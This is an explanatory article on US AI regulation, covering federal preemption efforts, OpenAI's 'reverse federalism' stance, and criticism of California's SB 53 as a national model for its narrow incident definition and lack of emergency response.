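AI companies have long sought federal protection from state rules. *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*, from the San Francisco Public Press, describes their lobbying and a plan by President Trump to penalise states financially for rules he considered harmful to innovation. Trump's December 2025 executive order added the threat of Justice Department lawsuits. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked in August.

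OpenAI now describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that eventually become a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said he wanted a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and that he expected progress in early 2027. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

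A federal law could improve reporting if it covered near misses and gave one agency the staff to investigate them. But if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, its narrow definition of an incident would apply nationwide, and New York could no longer use its rulemaking power to require companies to report more.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the national model, partly because the law includes no emergency response. The group argued that a government that learned of an imminent catastrophe from a report would need experts with a plan and the legal authority to act, and that SB 53 provides neither. It wrote this eight months before the Hugging Face breach, when Cal OES was still working out how to respond to a report.

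SB 53 remained in force in late 2026. The New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes. Any federal override would therefore have to displace rules companies already follow.
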